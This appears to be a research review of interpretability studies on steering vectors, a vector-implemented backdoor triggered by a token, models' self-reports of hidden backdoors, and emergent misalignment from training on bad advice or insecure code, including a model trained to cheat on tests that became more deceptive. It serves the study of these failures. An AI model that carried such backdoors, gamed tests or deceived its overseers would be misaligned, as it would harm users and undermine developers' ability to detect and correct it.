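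Training the vector for a single word can reproduce much of a change in a model's replies. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only its input vector. The training prompts asked ordinary questions and ended with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. The training replies shared a property, such as being one sentence long or being wrong. Across seven such properties, the new word closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal replies and the training replies.

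The model could also describe what the word meant, although no training example did so. Hewitt and colleagues checked these descriptions by putting them into prompts in place of the word. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap, but the best single-word synonyms closed only 39%. Some synonyms made no sense to a human reader. For the word that had come to mean "one sentence long", the model gave "lack", and asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. All the original weights were frozen, so the model already had whatever it needed to turn the new vector into a behaviour and a description.

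### What the vectors mean

Wang and colleagues tried to interpret their own vectors with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output matrix directly to a vector and lists the vocabulary tokens with the highest scores. For the model trained on safe choices, the top ten tokens at layer 22 included "lowering", "cautious", "reductions" and "cautions", along with words for reducing or lowering in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. On the risk-seeking side, *Interim Research Report* found "thrilling" and "exhilarating".

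The scores alone are weak evidence, since the highest was 0.08 for the safety vector and 0.072 for the Tokyo vector, whose list consisted of unrelated tokens such as "teger", "URI" and "engender", none of them about Japan. The safety vector is convincing because its list has words with similar meanings in several languages, although it also includes "clarinet". The researchers also checked the top ten tokens by hand for layers 20 to 29. The share related to risk or safety fell at roughly the same layers as the LoRAs' test performance. Vectors trained from scratch were harder to interpret than extracted ones, and the vectors for the other tasks did not appear interpretable.

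A vector that is unreadable under the logit lens may still have a meaning, because the lens skips all the layers between the vector and the output. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make models refuse requests or stop refusing them. One of their trained vectors for Gemma 2 2B gave nonsense under the logit lens, including "httphttps" and the Italian word for "disambiguation". When they passed it through the value and output matrices of individual attention heads before applying the lens, the top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". The Tokyo vector might become readable in the same way.

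Comparing the vectors with each other raises a harder problem for the idea that training finds a model's own concept. An obvious vector for a codename is the average activation over many uses of "London" minus the activations for "City 12345". Wang and colleagues found that adding this vector wherever the codename appears works well in early layers, but the vectors they trained were very different from it. In the function task, a trained vector had very low cosine similarity with the vector computed this way for its own function, no higher than with those for other functions. Vectors trained from different random starting points also had low cosine similarity with one another. Even in the choice task, *Interim Research Report* gives a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the trained safety vector and the one extracted from the LoRA.

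Vectors with low cosines may still share an important component. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with some shared direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.25. Cheng and colleagues found something like this for refusal. They made vectors in three ways, by averaging and by two kinds of training, and the cosines between them ranged from 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced which connections between the model's components carried each vector's effect. The sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set for one vector also carried most of the effect of another. Random sets twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect.

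If the same is true of cities and functions, different training runs find different vectors that activate the same mechanism. Each run may instead find a vector that produces the right answers through its own accidental mechanism. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, at one layer in each model, so their result makes the first explanation plausible for Wang's vectors but doesn't establish it. Tracing the connections for several vectors trained on the same function would help distinguish between the two explanations.

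### A backdoor from a constant vector

On the backdoor task, the trained vector got almost every validation question right, as did the LoRA. This is surprising because the right choice depends on whether the trigger is in the prompt, and the researchers added the same vector at the last token either way.

The explanation probably lies in attention. A vector added at the last token leaves the keys and values at earlier positions as they were, but it can change the last token's query, and with it how much the model reads from each earlier position. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, give the algebra for a vector *r* added directly to a query *q*. The score for position *j* becomes

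$$\frac{(q+r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $k_j$ is the key at that position and *d* is the length of the query. Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Compared with another position *m*, position *j* therefore gains

$$\frac{r\cdot(k_j-k_m)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Attention doesn't change if all the keys have the same dot product with *r*. But if the trigger's key has a larger dot product with *r* than the other keys do, the trigger gets more attention whenever it is present.

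Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens with equal scores, so each gets 2% of the attention, and *r* adds 4 to the score of a trigger token and nothing to the others. If one of the 50 tokens is the trigger, its share rises to $e^4/(e^4+49)$, or about 53%. If none is, every token keeps its 2%. If the trigger's value vector pushes towards risk, the last token receives a large push from it when the trigger is present and none when it is absent, even though *r* is the same in both cases.

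Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation and offer some preliminary evidence for it. When they ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries in every layer with those from the original model, the backdoor stopped working. The backdoor therefore needs the changed queries, but the experiment does not show that these queries direct attention to the trigger, or that the trigger's value vector points towards risk. Steering does not usually depend so heavily on queries. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention weights during refusal steering, performance fell by only 8.83% on average across three models, compared with 64% when they froze the values. But a refusal vector has to produce the same effect on every prompt, so the model does not need to look up a trigger.

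The test for out-of-context reasoning in the backdoor experiment was whether the model could report having a backdoor. Both the LoRA and the vector scored below the original model, so the experiment did not demonstrate out-of-context reasoning. Their near-perfect validation scores show only that they had learned the condition for questions like those in training. Because the LoRA also failed, the vector's failure is not evidence against the vector account.

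Nobody has settled why the model could not report its backdoor. *Interim Research Report* found that models with a backdoor reported having one less often than the original model did, and less often than a control model whose training had not tied the trigger to risk. A commenter pointed out that training on safe choices might have taught the models to deny having a backdoor, because having one sounds unsafe. But the researchers had also trained models to behave normally without the trigger, and these reported a backdoor no more often than the original model did. That left chance or the size of Gemma as possible reasons.

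Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, cite Wang and colleagues as showing that models are severely limited in describing behaviour hidden behind narrow triggers. One kind of backdoor in one model is thin evidence for such a broad claim, but Kutsyk and Zieliński's own experiments point the same way. For each of seven versions of Qwen3-14B with different hidden behaviours, they extracted a direction by comparing the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on neutral prompts. They then trained a second LoRA to keep the activations close to that direction while the model answered general questions about itself. With this LoRA, all seven models described their hidden behaviour at least some of the time. A random direction produced no reports. Steering with the same ingredients, without training a LoRA, also produced none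 on the one dataset where they tried it. A model may thus have a direction for its hidden behaviour that does not affect its answers when it is asked to describe itself.

### Is there a separate mechanism for self-awareness?

When a model describes a tendency it acquired in fine-tuning, researchers call this behavioural self-awareness. The vector account of the choice task does not require the self-examination that this term suggests. If training pushes the activations towards risk, the push could affect both the model's answer to "which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and its choice between two gambles.

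*Interim Research Report* tests this idea. The training data were 288 multiple-choice questions. In one, the model had to choose between a meme certain to get 100 likes and one that would get either 1,000 or none. The researchers assembled four sets of ten test questions. One set asked about the model's attitude to risk, another asked nearly the same questions without the word "you", a third posed choices in a new format, and the last came from the validation set. They added the extracted vector at each of the model's 48 layers in turn, at many strengths. The vector worked at roughly the same layers for all four sets, and removing "you" made little difference. The researchers took this as a sign that there might be no separate mechanism for awareness.

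A commenter disagreed, arguing that the vector could contain both a tendency and a weaker awareness of it, which would fit its smaller effect on the awareness questions. The commenter also argued that asking whether safety is better than risk is hardly different from asking which one the model prefers. A researcher replied that the evidence was indeed not conclusive, but that effect sizes were not comparable across different sets of questions.

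The main replication is by Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained a different model on each of three tasks: risky choices, insecure code, and Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring"). They then asked each model about itself, for example whether the code it writes is secure. The table shows the percentage of answers they counted as self-aware.

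| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-one LoRA on one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Extracted vector (first principal component) | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

As with Gemma 3, vectors trained from scratch match or beat the single-layer LoRA, and extracted vectors do slightly worse. In the word game, the LoRA on all layers does slightly better than everything else.

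The result from the extracted vectors does not cleanly test whether a constant strength is enough. All the shifts from a rank-one LoRA lie on one line, so their first principal component should be the LoRA's own column, *b*. The risk LoRA's column should then have cosines of equal size with the code LoRA's column and principal component, but they are 0.02 and −0.27. The shifts behind that component therefore cannot have been the adapter's immediate output alone.

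Bozoukov and colleagues also compared vectors for risk with vectors for insecure code, both from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and found mostly small cosine similarities. Removing the code vectors' component from the risk vectors, or the reverse, hardly changed the results. When they used the vectors from one task on the questions for the other, only 10% to 22% of the answers counted as self-aware. This last result rules out the explanation that the vectors make a model attribute any bad trait to itself. It also suggests that they contain no general capacity for self-description. The researchers conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain. A simpler reading is that one vector represents risk and the other insecure code, and that whichever concept is active shapes the model's answers about itself.

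The strongest evidence against a single risk concept behind both what models say about their risk-taking and how they act comes from steering models that had not been fine-tuned for risk-taking. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, made risk vectors in nine ways for four open models. They measured the effects on two personality questionnaires and on two games in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward and risks losing it. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking people, or of broader personality types, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but changed play in none of 40. Vectors made from the model's own decisions in the games changed play in all 16 comparisons but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. The two groups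 of vectors were nearly perpendicular. Adding one kind and subtracting the other moved reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might strengthen a link between behaviour and self-report that is weak in the original model. That may be true of LoRAs, but it cannot explain the vectors that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch, because the weights stayed frozen and the vectors must have used a link that was already there. The difference more likely comes from the tasks. Saying which of two memes one would post is a stated preference, much closer to answering a questionnaire than to turning over cards. The game vectors also seem to have learned little that was general, since they kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers moved them from one game to the other. If so, the choice task shows a vector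 carrying over from one kind of statement about risk to another, but it is weak evidence about whether a model's self-description would match its conduct.

Other studies of self-report also give reason for caution. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations and found a correlation of only 0.04 between the predictions and what the models did. Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, so most of what models say about themselves is apparently generic. Fine-tuning can still shift a model's self-description in the same direction as its behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models with emergent misalignment described themselves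 as more harmful, and these descriptions moved back towards normal after further training realigned the models. The effect was clear in models trained on trivia and weaker in those trained on code. A shift along one direction that affects both behaviour and self-description would produce this pattern, but so would separate changes to each, and the study did not look for a vector.

### Do the vectors point to existing concepts?

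Wang and colleagues' version of the vector account, which they call a "fuzzy hypothesis", is that both LoRA and direct training find a vector for a concept the model already represents, and that existing circuits then produce the out-of-context reasoning from it.

The claim about existing circuits is well supported, because when training changes only one vector and no weights, everything that turns the vector into an answer must already have been in the model. Gemma did not learn to write a function definition from the training data for $3x+2$, so that ability, and its connection to whatever the vector changed, came from earlier training.

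The claim that the vector points to the model's own representation of the concept is well supported only for risk and safety, where the vocabulary readout makes sense. For the function task, the vectors are unlike the difference between the real name and the codename, and unlike each other. The Tokyo vector is unreadable. One could keep the hypothesis by assuming that a concept has many equivalent directions, as *Interim Research Report* does for safety, but then "this vector" in the hypothesis no longer refers to a single direction. To try to disprove the claim, one could find the parts of the model that respond to the word "Tokyo" in ordinary text, then check whether the trained vector activates them and whether it still works without them.

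The evidence that LoRA works in the same way is weaker still. It consists of the collinear shifts and the extracted vectors, which reproduce the behaviour less reliably than the LoRA itself. These are sufficiency tests, and Wang and colleagues report no necessity test, either on the finished LoRA or during training.

Their tasks also leave out the cases in *Connecting the Dots* that would be hardest for a single vector. A model that learns five cities at once needs a different shift for each codename, and one vector can supply them all only if the shifts differ just in strength or sign. A LoRA could store five vectors and use the codename to select one, but that selection would be a large part of what it had learned. In another of the original tasks, GPT-3.5 was trained on the mixed inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions, so there was no codename to attach a vector to. When asked which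 two functions they were, it did poorly, but better than chance.

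## Does broad misalignment run along one direction?

A vector for Tokyo only has to change how a model treats one codename, whereas emergent misalignment affects answers on many unrelated subjects. The vector account can explain this breadth if a single persona direction causes all of it. If so, training on different kinds of bad data should shift models along the same direction, steering a model without such training along that direction should produce the whole range of misbehaviour, and removing a direction found in one misaligned model should reduce misalignment in another. The first studies, in 2025, mostly matched these predictions, but later studies with more kinds of data and finer measures of behaviour matched them less well.

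### OpenAI's persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to search for the concept that fine-tuning affected, rather than choosing one in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Each feature's direction is fixed, but its strength varies with the text, and the texts on which it is strongest often suggest what it represents. The researchers trained their autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations for part of the model's pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features.

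They then ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts that can elicit misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The most effective feature had ranked tenth by increase in strength. It is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it "toxic persona". Most of the other nine related to sarcasm or fiction, such as satirical bad advice, lists of what not to do, and scathing reviews.

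Adding the "toxic persona" feature's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in the feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, and it gave some early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, activation rose with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Activation also rose in a GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored zero for misalignment but was more deceptive than its control and more likely to remove safety checks.

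Like Marks and colleagues, the researchers trace the misbehaviour to characters that the model learned in pretraining. In this explanation, training strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes the bad training examples easier to predict, and the character's other habits get stronger too. After training that rewarded bad answers, some of OpenAI's reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in the thinking they write out before answering. The character explanation fits the vector account and the belief-update account equally well.

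The features that fine-tuning changed most were not the ones that did most to cause misalignment. The features are numbered by how much they increased, and none of the nine that increased more than "toxic persona" is among the ten that steer best. Eight of those ten ranked below 50th.

### Persona vectors as a measurement

*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) automatically extracts a vector for a named trait using only a description of the trait in ordinary language, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The model answers questions under an instruction to show the trait and again under an opposite instruction. The vector is the difference between the average activations under the two instructions, as in Panickssery and colleagues' method for sycophancy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) adopts a version from Chen and colleagues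 and others that averages activations over whole answers instead of single answer letters.

A vector made this way comes from the original model, so it can serve as a ruler for later changes. If *Δ* is the average shift in activations between the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts, the movement along the persona vector *v* is

$$\frac{\Delta\cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning moves models along such vectors, which they treat as an explanation of emergent misalignment. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), they also showed that the vectors can identify training data that will give a model a particular persona. *Concept Influence* gets higher accuracy by combining the vectors with gradients, which suggests that the vectors alone don't capture all of the data's effects.

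The directions probably exist well before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts them, including one for "evil", from checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, and uses them to steer the same checkpoints. The method produced no vector at some checkpoints because the model's answers were incoherent or did not express the persona.

Subtracting a persona vector while the model writes suppresses the trait. Chen and colleagues also recommend preventative steering, in which developers add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. However, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied the technique to sycophancy and hallucination in three models and found that it also changed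 which requests the models refused, by an amount that depended on the trait.

A projection onto the persona vector can miss most of a shift in activations. If fine-tuning moves the activations a distance of 10, but only 2 along the persona vector, the cosine is 0.2 and only 4% of the squared length lies along the vector. That 4% may still cause the misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt found a mixture of this kind in Qwen2.5: a large erosion of the alignment training, which was not specific to misaligned models, and a nearly perpendicular movement along the persona direction, which was.

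### One quantity or one direction?

If misalignment runs along one direction, a model's misbehaviour in one field should predict its misbehaviour in others, since both depend on how far training has pushed it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity of this sort. They trained five models on unsafe medical or extreme-sports advice, varying the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, and measured the rate of unsafe answers inside the training field and outside it. The two rates were related by

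$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For each pair of fields, one line fitted all five models well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67.

A single push would produce such a line. Suppose training pushes a model by an amount *s*, which raises its tendency to answer unsafely in field *d* by $k_d s$. Suppose also that an answer is unsafe when this tendency plus normally distributed noise exceeds a threshold $t_d$. Then

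$$p_d = \Phi(k_d s - t_d), \quad\text{so}\quad \Phi^{-1}(p_d) = k_d s - t_d.$$

Eliminating *s* from the equations for two fields gives a straight line with slope $k_{\text{out}}/k_{\text{in}}$. The line is evidence of one underlying quantity, but that quantity need not be movement along one direction, because *s* could be anything that grows during training, including an accumulation of side effects.

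The slope depends on which weights were changed. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63, and when they trained only the last three, it was 0.37. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of fields. The same rate of bad medical advice can therefore come with more or less misbehaviour elsewhere, which would not happen if every route to unsafe advice passed through the same direction with the same effects.

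They also steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct one layer at a time, with vectors from a model trained on unsafe advice, and the slope did not fall with depth in the same way. Steering worked best in the middle layers and produced so few unsafe answers in the early and late layers that the comparison is weak there. Sycophancy looked more like a single direction, since its slopes were close to 1 whether training changed the first layers or the last.

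### Several features, several kinds of misalignment

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same field (medicine, law or security), so that changes due to the field would cancel out. From the features that shifted most, they picked 126 candidates whose descriptions suggested behavior such as jailbreaks, deception or sarcasm.

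Steering with 25 of the 126 features (20%) caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for the most misaligned fine-tuned version. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective feature reached only 16%, less than any of the fine-tuned versions. Strong steering alone does not explain these effects. In the three models with reported figures, features chosen at random from the same list of large shifts averaged 0.2% or less at their most effective strength, while the selected features averaged between 2% and 5%.

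The size of a feature's shift did not predict how much misalignment it caused when steered, which is consistent with the ranks in OpenAI's list. Averaging the shifts or taking their first principal component may therefore miss the cause of misalignment, because both methods give the most weight to whatever shifted most.

Different features also caused different misbehaviour. On the same prompt, the three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B produced a fantasy of being worshipped by the whole world, rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for collective mobilization. In OpenAI's experiments, the "toxic persona" feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code more often mentioned privacy violations or a desire for control, and those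 trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice strengthened a feature for sarcasm in fiction and led to more absurd answers, while fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice strengthened a feature for understatement.

Vetter and colleagues' results on suppression also weaken the argument from steering in both directions. Subtracting one of the Gemma 2 features cut misalignment to about 1% in all three fields, but the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably reduce it when subtracted. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed worked as well as subtracting harmful ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. Steering that reduces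 misalignment may therefore outweigh the change that caused it rather than reverse it.

Fine-tuning can also strengthen a harmful feature without causing much misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated each of 23 harmful features, then fine-tuned the models on them. The intended feature became more active in 21 cases. But for the three features they followed up, training on the human-written documents made the models incoherent and produced few misaligned answers. Training on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote on the same themes produced up to 10.8% misalignment, with only 5% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents had a smaller effect, so the content and the form of the training data both contribute.

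In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of misbehaviour more systematically. They trained eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored each of the 104 resulting models on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Each score runs from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible rate). The usual eight-question misalignment rate tracked the average of these scores well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much less informative about which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical misalignment rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test questions would produce.

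Many of these pairs involve different original models, and the same direction could have different effects in each, so the benchmark is an imperfect test of the one-direction claim. The profiles also became more alike at high rates of misalignment. However, fine-tuning can change a model's behavior even when the reported misalignment rate is zero. Training on insecure code gave an average rate of zero on the eight questions across the eight models, but it raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

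### Directions from advice and from code

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to a single direction. It reports that Soligo and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets and found cosine similarities between them mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues suspected that this agreement depended on the form of the data, because in the medical, financial and sports datasets a person asks for advice and gets bad advice, while the insecure code dataset doesn't have this form.

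The researchers rewrote some of the datasets to separate form from content. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation and receives false advice. The rewritten version puts the same false rule into a Python function. They also converted to code a dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and they turned insecure code into bad programming advice. On average, the code versions were about half as effective at causing misalignment as the non-code versions.

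They then took the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers in each fine-tuned model, and compared the resulting directions across all layers.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
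| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The directions for medical advice and musical taste nearly coincide when both datasets are conversations, even though the subjects have little in common. When the same medical advice is written in two forms, the cosine between the two directions is only 0.46. Form therefore seems to matter at least as much as content. However, the code datasets caused less misalignment, so their directions may be based on fewer or milder misaligned answers. That would make the directions noisier, and noise pulls cosines towards zero.

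Noise is a less natural explanation for the next result. Li and colleagues ablated directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which means subtracting each activation's component along the direction. For a direction *v* of length one, an activation *h* becomes

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced its share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. If both models' misalignment ran along one direction, the second ablation should also have reduced misalignment, and if the directions were merely unrelated, it should have made little difference.

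Perhaps the medical model's activations lay on the safe side of the insecure-code direction, and setting this component to zero moved them towards misbehaviour. The ablation may instead have damaged something that keeps the model's answers safe. The comparison covers one model and includes no random direction, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. It does show that a direction which separates good from bad answers in one misaligned model can be harmful to remove from another.

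### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues also asked which prompts a fine-tuned model will answer badly. They took 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 that a small model could answer in an evil way when told to. For each prompt *x*, they measured the distance from the training data inside the original model:

$$d(x) = 1-\cos\big(h(x),\,\mu\big).$$

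Here $h(x)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token and $\mu$ is the average activation over the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model, updating all its weights, and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for evilness from 0 to 100. They tested twelve combinations of model and dataset, four using insecure code and the rest using bad advice.

In every combination, misalignment fell as distance grew. The average Spearman rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models, so the pattern came from the training and not from the prompts alone. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each combination, although the pattern held across many layers. For the advice datasets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a bad answer.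 Insecure code showed no such tendency, so open-endedness can't fully explain the pattern.

They compared this pattern with what happens when the original model is prompted to behave badly, either by a system prompt telling it to be evil or by eight evil answers placed before the question. The table gives the correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure-code data across the unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts.

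| Source of the bad behaviour | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. The averages support this, but the results for individual models are less clear. The evil prompt's mean correlation is −0.08 largely because a strong negative correlation in Olmo and a strong positive one in Gemma cancel out, and in Olmo the prompt produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The comparison is also a little unfair, because a model that has only been told to be evil has never seen the insecure code, so there is no obvious reason for its behaviour to depend on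 distance from that code. The experiment does rule out that fine-tuning makes a model equally evil everywhere.

Misalignment could fade with distance from the training data even if it runs along a single direction, as long as the size of the shift varies. A rank-one weight change shifts every input along the same direction by an amount $a\cdot x$, which may well be largest for inputs like those in training. The distance effect is therefore evidence only against a shift of constant size, and the evidence against a shared direction comes from the cosines between datasets.

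In a last experiment, the researchers appended one or a few random tokens to the eight standard questions. The added tokens hardly change a question's meaning, but its average evilness score varied by 52 to 74 points across endings. Neither distance nor the usual misalignment direction reliably predicted the changes. For the usual direction, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.69 across six tests, which included both paraphrases and random endings.

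They did better with a direction fitted for the purpose. If $\tilde x_i$ is the original model's activation for prompt *i* after subtracting the training average, and $y_i$ is the evilness of the fine-tuned model's answer, the direction is the vector *w* that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\tilde x_i\cdot w-y_i)^2+\alpha\|w\|^2.$$

The second term keeps *w* from growing too long. The correlations of *w* with the changes in evilness ranged from 0.33 to 0.75. So Li and colleagues' own best predictor is also a single direction, but it is fitted separately for each model and dataset.

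### What could the directions share?

A defender of the vector account could make the weaker claim that each family of datasets has one direction. The evidence for this is good within the advice family. In Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf found a cosine similarity of 0.90 between directions from models trained independently on medical, financial and sports advice, compared with 0.11 by chance.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that the agreement extends to the attention heads that contribute to misalignment. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on each of the same three subjects. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far inserting each head's output into the original model moved that model's activations towards the copy's misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. When they replaced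 each copy's top five heads with the original model's versions, misalignment fell from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts, but the falls for finance and sports are too large to be sampling error.

The explanation is weaker if it holds only within families of datasets. A direction that appears after training on bad advice and unpopular tastes, but not on insecure code, looks more like a way of talking to users than an evil character. It also doesn't explain why training on insecure code causes broad misalignment, the finding that started the research.

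Another reply is that misalignment occupies a small subspace with a handful of directions. Drake and Eberstadt, who induced misalignment in one Qwen model by transplanting a direction from another, describe the persona as partly shared and structured rather than as a single universal axis. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), ten principal components capture 60% to 70% of the information about misalignment. Activations on ordinary text can also be concentrated in a few components, so this figure is weak evidence without a comparison with harmless training.

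Nadaf's evidence is stronger. Nadaf gave the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once with a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once with a cautious one, and found the four directions that best captured the difference between the two runs. Nadaf did this separately for four fields, including code. The four resulting small subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score 0.0008. About 89% of the code subspace lay within the core that all four shared.

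This does not contradict Li and colleagues' cosine of −0.04, because two vectors can share a subspace and still be perpendicular. Nadaf's subspaces capture how the original model represents a speaker it has been told is reckless, whereas Li and colleagues' directions come from models already trained on the data. Nadaf also used the same kind of contrast in every field, which favours overlap, and subspaces for formal versus casual style overlapped even more, at 0.80. The original model may represent a reckless coder and a reckless doctor similarly, while training on insecure code mostly changes something else. Nadaf later prevented misalignment by removing the subspace during training, but judging by the published models, this was on advice data, so the question remains open for code.

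The title of Arturi and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, indicates that they look for the common structure in the weights. A shared subspace of weight changes would not imply a shared direction in activations, because the effect of a weight change depends on the input. The same change could shift activations in one direction on code prompts and in another on medical prompts.

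The remaining possibility is that different vectors can trigger the same underlying cause. Something similar happens with refusal, where Cheng and colleagues found that vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.10 acted through nearly the same connections. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers indirect support. In its artificial tasks, misalignment spread further between fields when the aligned model had learned the task well, and the paper suggests that well-learned tasks may rely on computations that several fields share.

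Haseeb and Tahir's method could test this idea. They have shown that the three shared heads are partly interchangeable. Moving the heads' outputs from one advice-trained copy to another restored between 59% and 119% of their effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. They did not test a model trained on code. If the same heads carried its misalignment, and still worked when moved into an advice-trained copy, the cause would be shared even though the directions are nearly perpendicular. If different heads carried it, insecure code and bad advice would probably produce similar behaviour through separate mechanisms.

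## How can unrelated data install a direction?

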